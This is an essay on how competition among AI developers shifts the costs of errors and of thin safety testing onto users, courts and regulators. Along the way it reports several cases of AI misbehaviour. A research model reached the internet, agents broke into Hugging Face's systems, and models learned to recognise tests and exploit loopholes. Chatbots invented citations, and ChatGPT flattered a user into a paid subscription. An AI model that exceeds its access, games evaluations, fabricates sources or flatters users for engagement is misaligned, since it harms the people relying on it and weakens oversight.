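The best-known evidence that real companies have cut corners on safety testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report based on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days to evaluate o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the shorter schedule "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Sources blamed pressure to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

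Part of the reduction in testing time may be harmless. An automated test can do in an afternoon what once took staff a week, and a company that has already tested several similar models knows where to look for problems. But with three weeks or less, outside testers usually cannot design new tests, build the software a test needs, or rerun a failed test, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They can still find obvious weaknesses. The European Union's code of practice calls for signatories to allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

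Safety teams also need time to interpret test results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, would have companies disclose how much time their teams had to do this before a launch. In some past releases, they had only hours or days. A team that gets a worrying result two days before launch can raise an alarm, but it has little time to find out whether the result was a fluke.

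The same number of days of testing also gives less assurance than it used to. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in them. A company would need to test for longer to be as sure as before.

Competition can increase testing as well as reduce it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes much of the testing that leading developers do to competitive, reputational and legal pressure. A bank choosing between two models may well prefer the one that outsiders have examined. But the paper also found wide differences between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting arrangements with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Companies trying to catch up may be taking more risks, as the trailing players did in the experiment, or they may sell to customers who don't ask about testing.

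Outside testing mostly happens when the company agrees to it, and the company often pays for it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their labs with access similar to an employee's. This could let outsiders learn sooner what a company has built. But it would help sustain restraint between rivals only if confidentiality agreements don't prevent the evaluators from reporting what they see.

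### Pledges, budgets and clauses about rivals

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control very powerful AI. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised amount.

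The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 would be 2% of its total if that total grew tenfold. If safety becomes harder as models improve, as in the example from Jensen and colleagues, a fixed amount of computing will meet less of the need each year.

Nobody outside AI companies knows how much they spend on safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes developers' safety practices and testing procedures as highly opaque. Even an honest company would have trouble giving a single figure, because it is unclear which spending counts as safety. Suppose a company spends $10bn on research, including $300m on a team with "safety" in its name and $700m on making the model invent fewer facts. Its safety share is 3% or 10%, depending on whether the $700m counts. The company might have spent that $700m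 even if it didn't care about safety, because customers want fewer invented facts.

There are no comparable figures over several years, so nobody can directly test whether competition has reduced safety spending. Safety spending has probably risen at the largest companies because their other spending has, but it could still have fallen as a share of the total. Budget figures also wouldn't show whether safety staff can delay a launch, which may matter more than how many of them there are.

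Twelve companies published or revised safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of the commitments were voluntary. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar exception.

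Critics can fairly call a clause that lets each company relax its safety commitments when another has a race to the bottom. It lets the least careful company influence the standard for all. But the model by Fudenberg and Koh offers a reason to include such a clause. In the middle range of risk, each firm can hold back because it expects the other to start racing if the first cheats. A company that promised restraint whatever happened would remove that threat. The clause can discourage cheating only if rivals care about the response and outsiders can check the facts behind it. A company that acts on a rumour about a competitor's model could start the race it was trying to avoid.

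Vague safety commitments also make it easier for developers to cut testing under competitive pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one framework set no testing frequency, either in months or in growth of computing power. The framework states only that the company "typically" repeats its evaluations as a model nears or completes training. A company that has fallen behind a rival could therefore skip a round of testing without breaking the framework's rules.

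Independent ratings have been poor. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that also helped fund the race experiment, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and both xAI and Meta a D. Those grades are well over a year old and depend partly on what each company chose to disclose, but they suggest that rivals under similar pressure can behave quite differently. Competition alone can't easily explain that difference.

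### The pauses of 2026

Two pauses at OpenAI in 2026 count against the idea that competition prevents AI companies from stopping. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, as Axios reported that month. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause in its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* and said that its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

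Anthropic then delayed training without any such incident. In an essay on November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei called this delay substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to one in September that had called for slower AI development. Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

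Releasing a model late could cost Anthropic a lot of money. At its third-quarter pace, the company takes in about $7.8bn every six weeks, so losing even a tenth of that would cost it nearly $800m. A company that cared only about staying ahead would not volunteer for a delay unless it expected greater trust or better relations with governments to make up for the loss. Anthropic had sold shares to the public that month, so it had a reputation to protect as well as investors to please.

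Anthropic's six-week training delay probably sets the company back much more than it reduces danger. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay and other companies keep working. Gan found a similar problem with acting alone. If one of the three labs cut its research almost to nothing, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the risk would fall by about a quarter as much as under a rule that applied to all three.

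But the estimate measures only lost time. Six weeks of better security could prevent theft of the model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same date. A public delay also gives rivals some evidence that restraint is possible, which matters when each is guessing what the others will do. Amodei evidently does not think voluntary delays are enough. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit among the principles Amodei proposed for legislation.

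These pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks and still be a leading company. They are weaker evidence about ordinary chatbot errors, such as giving a wrong notice period, because the companies paused over security, alignment and a model that reached the internet, all of which could threaten the companies themselves.

### Antitrust law

If one company's restraint achieves little, all of them could agree to slow down together, but that could be illegal in the United States. An agreement among competitors to release products more slowly looks much like an agreement to sell less, which usually harms customers.

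On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption.

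The subscribers' worry is reasonable even if their case turns out to be weak. In the earlier example with a 3% hazard, and assuming a 10% discount rate, each firm's future is worth 12.5 times its current yearly profit if both hold back and 11.1 times if both race. The firms gain from holding back because they avoid a disaster, whereas a cartel gains because customers pay more or wait longer. These two kinds of restraint can look the same from outside, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

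AI developers can sometimes exercise restraint without an agreement. In one model, each firm watches what the other does and responds, and American law generally allows companies to make similar decisions independently. But firms can hardly verify a rival's restraint without sharing information about unreleased products, and such exchanges can become evidence of an agreement.

Agreements about safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law than agreements about speed. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, meaning that a court weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29 that covers internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop. Their promise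 to meet regularly and set standards may still raise antitrust concerns. In a November survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance from regulators.

A public authority can avoid much of this difficulty by setting the terms itself, as the states did when they made part of Meta's settlement depend on its rivals. The companies then don't have to negotiate with one another, and each has less reason to fear being the only one to slow down.

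## Who pays when an answer is wrong

Testing and safety work prevent some errors, and the rest reach users. Who bears the resulting losses depends on who acts on the answer, whom that harms, and what the developer promised in its contract. Court rulings are some of the best evidence of who bears them, because a judge who finds an invented case in a filing often records how it got there, who lost time over it, and who has to pay.

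### The path of one invented citation

Suppose the tenant sues the landlord for his hotel bill, and she defends herself without a lawyer.

1. She asks a chatbot for a case that supports her. It invents one, with a plausible name, court and date.
2. She cites the case in a document she files with the court.
3. The tenant's lawyer cannot find it. She tries several databases, since a case missing from one may be in another, and bills the tenant $900 for three hours.
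4. The judge's clerk repeats the search, and the judge writes two paragraphs about it while other cases wait.
5. The judge either warns the landlord or orders her to pay the tenant's extra legal costs.

| Who | If the judge only warns her | If the judge makes her pay |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | A weaker defense | A weaker defense and $900 |
| Tenant | $900 | Nothing, once she pays |
| Court | The clerk's and judge's time | The clerk's and judge's time |
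| Developer | Nothing | Nothing |

The landlord misjudged a risk. The tenant's $900 is an external cost unless the judge makes the landlord repay it, and the court's time is an external cost either way.

Judges complain about the time they spend on false citations generated by AI. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, wrote that her division had one of the country's busiest dockets and "scant resources to spare" for finding them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In New York, five invented cases in one motion forced Judge Lee Dunst to research lawyers' misconduct with AI instead of settling a routine point of procedure.

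A filing can be expensive to answer even when its citations are real. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* describes a woman who had settled a claim with the insurer Nippon Life. Her lawyer told her she could not reopen it, so she used ChatGPT to draft and file 21 motions, eight notices and a subpoena. Nippon is suing OpenAI to recover its legal bill for answering them, which it puts at about $300,000, or $10,000 per document. OpenAI calls the complaint meritless.

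### What the court database shows

Damien Charlotin's database of hallucinations in legal filings held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025. It held 2,184 on October 10, 2026, according to the legal-data company Vaquill, and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Vaquill sorted the 1,492 American entries in the October version. People representing themselves account for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In Britain, people without lawyers account for 64% of the entries in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear.

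The growth in cases appears to have stopped. Charlotin recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and only 117 for the fourth by late November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Part of it may be temporary, because he finds some decisions months after judges write them. His total grew by 150 between October 10 and late November, more than the 117 cases he had for the fourth quarter, so some of the added cases must date from earlier quarters.

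Subtler mistakes may also be replacing invented cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a test in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. Opposing counsel can show that a case does not exist, but has no reason to point out that a lawyer has dropped her client's best argument, so the client bears that loss and may never learn of it.

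Charlotin includes a decision only if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and, with a few exceptions, found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He therefore misses any false citation that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. He also finds American cases more easily than others because US court records are more accessible. But many entries are only warnings, and a few involve unconfirmed AI use.

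The count also can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If courts caught 1,000 such filings with invented cases in a year, the rate would be one in 1,000 if lawyers and litigants had filed a million, but one in 10,000 if they had filed ten million.

UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counted 367 federal cases with AI-made errors in 2025 and more than 220 in the first quarter of 2026. American federal trial courts receive roughly 300,000 new civil cases a year, so that is about one for every 800 new cases in 2025 and one for every 340 in early 2026. Charlotin doubts that there are "that many cases, all things considered". Lee, who had expected better technology to end the problem by now, still considers it significant. Both views are consistent with the figures, since these errors can be rare across the whole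 system and still cost an opponent thousands of dollars.

The database has the least information about developers. It lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers (about 79%). A court that does not know which model made up a case can hardly ask its developer to pay. Of the 117 entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and 30 to 40 mention products sold specifically to lawyers. ChatGPT's lead may only reflect its popularity.

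### Fines and repayments

Only 158 of the 587 lawyer entries list a dollar amount. The median is $3,000, based on both fines and payments of the other side's legal costs. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 entries.

The largest sum, $110,204, came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery in which the plaintiffs' lawyers filed 15 invented citations and eight invented quotations. The federal judge set a fine of $15,500, using the rates Oregon's Court of Appeals had adopted in December 2025 of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. The other $95,000 or so, about 86% of the total, went to the defendants for their legal costs. The judge also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. The court found that one of the plaintiffs might have produced some of the false material herself with an AI tool.

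Other recent penalties follow the same pattern:

| Case | Fine | Paid to the other side | Further consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiting (federal appeal, Tennessee) | $15,000 for each of two lawyers | Over $30,000, and double court costs | Possible discipline |
| Rivera (Alabama) | None reported | Over $47,000 | Three-month suspension and removal from the case |
| Heimkes (Alabama) | None reported | Over $55,000 | Referral to the state bar |
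| Chicago Housing Authority (Illinois) | None reported | $59,500 | None reported |

In Whiting, the judges had to check each citation themselves. They did not formally attribute the errors to AI, and held that lawyers must read every case they cite, however they found it. When a lawyer has to compensate her opponent, the payment can shift most of the cost her errors imposed on the opponent back to her. Nobody repays the court for its time, although fines go to the public.

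Published totals leave out a lot. ComplexDiscovery reported at least $145,000 in American sanctions for the first quarter of 2026. But courts awarded more than $225,000 in legal costs that quarter in Couvrette, Whiting, Rivera and Heimkes alone.

Opponents of people without lawyers recover much less. Of the 28 self-represented people whose cases Charlotin listed for January 9 to 22, 2026, 16 received a warning and only three had to pay anything. Judges have good reasons to be lenient, since these people often have little money and may not know that chatbots invent cases. But this leniency means the tenant in the earlier example has to pay his lawyer's $900 bill himself.

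Even the Oregon tariff would not give every lawyer a financial reason to check citations. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each with a 1% chance of being false, and the court catches every false one. The expected fine is 20 × 0.01 × $500, or $100. If checking a citation takes five minutes and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, checking all 20 costs $500. A lawyer who cared only about the fine would skip the check unless each citation had at least a 5% chance of being false. The threat of suspension, or of a $50,000 bill for the other side's costs, gives lawyers a stronger reason to check.

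Courts also base the penalty partly on how the lawyer responds after someone notices the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. This encourages honesty but makes the size of a fine a poor measure of the harm.

### People who cannot afford a lawyer

The same chatbots help people who would otherwise have no legal help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or too little, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant with a $1,500 claim cannot sensibly hire a lawyer at $300 an hour for more than a few hours. With a chatbot, he can at least find out which court to use, what to file and by when.

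Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that AI had improved access to justice and that the false citations were a reasonable tradeoff for using a technology that was not yet mature. He is well placed to judge how common the errors are, but they often burden the filers' opponents, who did not agree to that tradeoff.

Developers could also reduce invented citations without withdrawing their chatbots. Free Law Project, the American non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a free tool that looks up a citation in its collection of court decisions. Its software for developers can check every citation in a document against more than 18 million citations, and people can connect its database to several popular AI assistants. Running that check before the chatbot showed the landlord her case would cost the developer very little and could save the tenant $900. The check would not catch a real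 case that fails to support her argument, and it could wrongly flag a real case missing from the collection. Still, the developer could probably prevent an invented citation more cheaply than anyone who handles it later.

### Scientific references and bug reports

Invented references in scientific papers also shift work onto strangers. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, announced that it had scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and found about 100 invented references in 51 of them. Unlike the court database, this count comes from a known total, so we can calculate a rate. About 1% of the papers contained invented references, and if each paper had 50 references, about one reference in 2,400 was invented. GPTZero profits from concern about the problem, but anyone can look up a reference to see whether it exists.

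The conference's volunteer reviewers had already read these papers and missed the false references, so some of the work of checking references falls to readers. Librarians may also have to search for the sources. The Library of Virginia estimated in 2025 that ChatGPT had generated about 15% of the reference questions it received by email, some of them about records that did not exist. Requests for nonexistent records take librarians especially long, because they have to search everywhere a record might be to show that it does not exist.

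False bug reports take more time per item. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data. In July 2025 he estimated that about 20% of that year's security reports were worthless AI-generated text, and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Some members had only a few hours a week for the project.

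Curl also paid a reward for real vulnerabilities, which encouraged guessing, as a test does when it deducts nothing for wrong answers. Suppose a report takes five minutes to write with a chatbot and has a 1% chance of earning $1,000. The sender earns an average of $10 for five minutes' work, even though 99 reports in 100 waste the team's time. Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026.

AI has helped curl as well. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, and the developers made about 50 fixes as a result. Rogers knew enough to review the tools' output before sending it, and his list differed from the worthless reports largely because he did this checking himself instead of leaving it to the developers.

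### What the developers' terms cover

Developers' contracts make users responsible for most of that checking. The companies revise their terms often, but in the versions for American consumers in late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all warned that answers could be wrong. OpenAI told users not to treat answers as a "sole source of truth". Anthropic told users to confirm answers independently before relying on them, and Google told users not to rely on its AI for medical, legal or financial advice. Such warnings may not change how people behave, but they help a developer argue later that the user knew the risk.

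All four companies also limited what they would owe a user:

| Developer | Most it would owe a US consumer | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or the last 12 months' payments, whichever is greater | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days |
| Anthropic | $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is greater | California courts |
| Google | $200 or the last 12 months' payments, whichever is greater | California courts |
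| Meta | $100 or the last 12 months' payments, whichever is greater | California courts |

If the landlord pays $20 a month and a wrong answer leaves her with a $1,500 lawyer's bill, she could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. She would first have to show that the company owed her anything. Few people would spend weeks on a claim for $240. Suing as a group is the usual way to make small claims worth bringing, but OpenAI's arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator, prevents users from doing so.

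Courts can refuse to enforce these limits, particularly in cases of serious misconduct or physical injury, and consumers in Europe have stronger rights. The limits also bind only people who accepted them. The tenant never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so the $240 cap does not apply to him, although he would need a legal ground for making OpenAI pay.

Capping liability for a cheap product can be reasonable. A developer cannot know whether the person asking about a drug is a novelist or a nurse. Suppose one subscriber in 100 loses $10,000 a year through a wrong answer. Covering those losses in full would add $100 to every subscriber's yearly bill, including those who only ask for recipes. With a cap, the losses still occur, but the subscribers who received the wrong answers bear nearly all of them, and the developer has less reason to prevent them.

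Business customers get better protection against copyright and similar claims. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise to defend many paying business customers if someone sues them for infringement over a model's output. This promise, called an *indemnity*, has conditions, such as that the customer did not knowingly copy someone's work. The standard indemnities do not cover false answers, and business contracts usually limit other claims to about a year's fees. A very large customer may be able to negotiate more protection.

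Developers have reasons to treat losses from copyright claims differently from losses from false answers. They chose the training data that leads to copyright claims, and many businesses would not have bought the product without protection against those claims. How much a false answer costs depends much more on what the customer does with it.

Some indemnities protect the developer rather than the customer. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms required business users to cover OpenAI's losses if a third party sued over their use of the product. If a small letting agency used ChatGPT under those terms to advise a landlord, and the tenant sued OpenAI, the agency could have to pay OpenAI's legal bill. Meta's license for Llama, its family of models that anyone can download, contains a similar duty. Meta's clause is easier to defend because the company earns no fee from most Llama users and cannot see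 what they do with the models. But it still leaves the whole risk with whoever builds a product from Llama and with their customers.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A deployer cannot easily pass the loss on to its customers, as Air Canada found. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he looked for flights on the airline's website. The site's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. But Air Canada did not give bereavement refunds after travel, and it refused his application. It later offered him a $200 coupon.

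Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and he called the argument remarkable. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers answered that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another.

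He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02 for an error that Moffatt would otherwise have paid for.

The case probably did not involve generative AI, although it is often described as a ruling on it. Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tribunal did not explain how the chatbot worked. A small-claims tribunal's decision also does not bind other courts. Its reasoning was ordinary, though, because a company must take reasonable care over the information it publishes for customers, whether an employee or a program writes it.

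The decision leaves open whether the chatbot's supplier repaid Air Canada. If a deployer had the same dispute today over a model from a large developer, a liability cap of one year's fees would easily cover C$812. It would not cover about C$8m in claims from 10,000 customers with the same complaint. The deployer would then pay most of that amount and would have a strong reason to demand a more accurate model. But it would face those claims only if customers did as Moffatt did, keeping a screenshot of the conversation and spending more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars.

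### Insurance and reserves

Someone who wins damages in court can collect only what the loser is able to pay. Many small deployers rely on liability insurance to cover such damages, and some insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

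Suppose the letting agency has $60,000 in assets, and its chatbot gives many of its landlords the wrong notice period. The landlords' tenants win $400,000 from the agency. If the agency has a $1m policy that covers the error, the tenants receive the full $400,000. If the policy excludes AI, they share the agency's $60,000, or 15 cents for each dollar they won. Even if the agency recovered a year's fees of $6,000 from the developer, that would add only 1.5 cents per dollar.

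Insurers reasonably worry that a thousand letting agents who use the same model may all make the same mistake in the same week. When agents give bad advice without a shared model, their mistakes differ and happen at different times, so an insurer can predict the yearly total. Even so, in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, through Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by faulty AI tools, including chatbots. If such insurers charge less to cover reliable models, deployers will have another reason to buy those models.

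Large developers also have trouble buying enough insurance, but they have far more money. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for new AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy gave a much lower figure. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for claims. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5bn to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries, five times OpenAI's reported cover. By October 2026 Anthropic had about $131bn on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so a settlement of that size would take a little over 1% of that.

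Ordinary errors would cost far less. If Anthropic had to pay the $3,000 median sum for each of the 2,334 cases in Charlotin's database, including those caused by other companies' models, it would owe about $7m, less than it takes in per hour at its third-quarter pace.

A company can also have the cash to pay legal claims without recording them as a cost. American accounting rules require it to record a legal loss only when the loss is probable and can be reasonably estimated. Claims over wrong answers are new and their outcomes uncertain, so many will not meet that test. A product manager looking at the accounts will see the cost of an extra month of testing, but may not see any cost for the errors it would prevent.

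### What Anthropic told investors

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic told investors that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over AI agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. These agents act for a customer with little supervision. One with access to a company's systems might delete data or move money, possibly irreversibly. Anthropic added that the law has not settled whether an agent's action counts as a product or a service, or when it binds the customer who deployed the agent.

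A clause telling the customer to verify the output is less realistic for agents, the products developers now most want to sell, than for chatbots. A landlord can look up a rule before she acts on a chatbot's answer, but a business that lets an agent work alone for days has no such chance before each step. Paying someone to watch every step would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

Anthropic warned that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a disaster, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also told investors that delaying or restricting a model for further testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic was therefore warning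 investors that they could lose money from either too little safety or too much. Companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts. But they are hard to reconcile with any claim that a developer's contracts have already shifted all the risk to others.

Chakravorti describes another cost, which customers bear before anything goes wrong. He argues that people can oversell AI's productivity gains by ignoring the cost of checking its work, and that shareholders should know about that cost. Suppose a law firm saves $100,000 a year by drafting with Claude but spends $40,000 checking the drafts. Its real gain is $60,000. If it stops checking, its accounts will show the full $100,000, but the lawyers on the other side will have to check its citations.

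## What falls on regulators

When a developer releases a product early, public officials have to do part of the work of finding out whether it is safe, and they know less about it than the company does. An official who suspects that a chatbot is harming people can't look up the evidence, because the developer holds the conversations, the test results and the record of which model wrote which answer.

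In the United States, much of this work has gone to state attorneys general. They are their states' chief legal officers, usually elected, and can sue companies for deceiving consumers.

### Noticing harm and proving its cause

Suppose a chatbot gives thousands of landlords the wrong notice period, and 10,000 tenants lose money. If one tenant in 100 complains to the state, and one in ten of those who complain knows that a chatbot was involved, officials receive ten useful complaints nationwide, and at least 40 of the 50 states receive none. The developer could search its chatbot's conversations for the question and count the wrong answers.

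The developer has an even larger advantage in proving cause, because it can run an A/B test comparing how many users of the old and new models show signs of distress. An attorney general can't run that test, and knows only that some people had a breakdown while using ChatGPT and that, among hundreds of millions of users, some would have had one anyway. The company may also have replaced the model by the time a court orders it to hand over its records.

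Officials can act faster when the victim can investigate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed and told OpenAI, and California sued four months later. By contrast, the first state suit over ChatGPT's effects on ordinary users came more than two years after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the main model at issue.

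### From launch to complaint

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases and withdraws the flattering update. Adam Raine, 16, dies by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI about children |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general write to AI companies about sycophancy and delusions |
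| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o |
| June 1, 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
| June 12, 2026 | A coalition of 42 attorneys general serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces a version of ChatGPT for teenagers |
| October 14, 2026 | Eight more states sue |
| November 16, 2026 | California sues over the Hugging Face attack |

The launch date comes from NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. Officials first tried persuasion. In September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" after talking to Sam Altman about children's safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The December letter asked for outside audits and a way to tell users when a chatbot had sent them harmful messages. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the Consumer Financial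 Protection Bureau, argues in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (2026) that the companies appear to have largely ignored the letter. She is not a neutral judge, because she wants more states to sue, but a company can ignore a letter without paying a penalty.

In June, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI, legally demanding records on advertising, engagement, health data, sycophancy and the treatment of minors and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. New York's attorney general served the subpoena for the whole coalition. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* explains that states have worked this way for decades, with one office leading and sharing what it finds with the others. This saves 42 offices from each fighting for the same document. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according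 to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

Florida had sued 11 days earlier without waiting for that evidence. OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o and said it had since added more advanced safety features, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. The model had been available for 21 months and was retired three and a half months before the suit. Kentucky had sued over a chatbot before Florida did, filing against the maker of Character.AI earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

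### What Florida alleges

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is 83 pages long and names Altman as a defendant alongside OpenAI. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, a claim over conduct that harms a whole community.

Florida alleges that OpenAI's advertisements show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and manage people's health without disclosing that it can be wrong. The state cites the European finding that about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news had significant problems, and a study in which people using AI got a wrong diagnosis as often as people who tried to diagnose themselves. Both findings are less damaging than they sound. The news figure includes poor sourcing as well as false statements. The medical result is a good reason to doubt the advertisements, but as Florida describes it, people who used AI did no worse than those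 who didn't.

Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT, that the free version does not check users' ages, and that OpenAI collects children's data without the parental consent that federal rules require. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if a family links the child's account to a parent's.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would talk longer, supply more training data and buy subscriptions. One example is Allan Brooks, who never finished high school and came to believe during weeks of conversation that he had made a great mathematical discovery. ChatGPT told him he needed a paid plan to develop it, and he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later found that the chatbot had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges. This is good evidence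 that ChatGPT flattered Brooks and got him to subscribe, but not that OpenAI planned for it to do so. OpenAI says that several changes to its training combined to make the model flatter people more than it intended. A court would need to see OpenAI's records of what managers knew when they approved the model.

Florida alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of several months so that it could launch a day before Google's new model, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. The state also alleges that OpenAI gave its team working on controlling very powerful AI only 1% to 2% of its computing power after promising 20%. The promise covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke it without knowing which total the 1% to 2% refers to.

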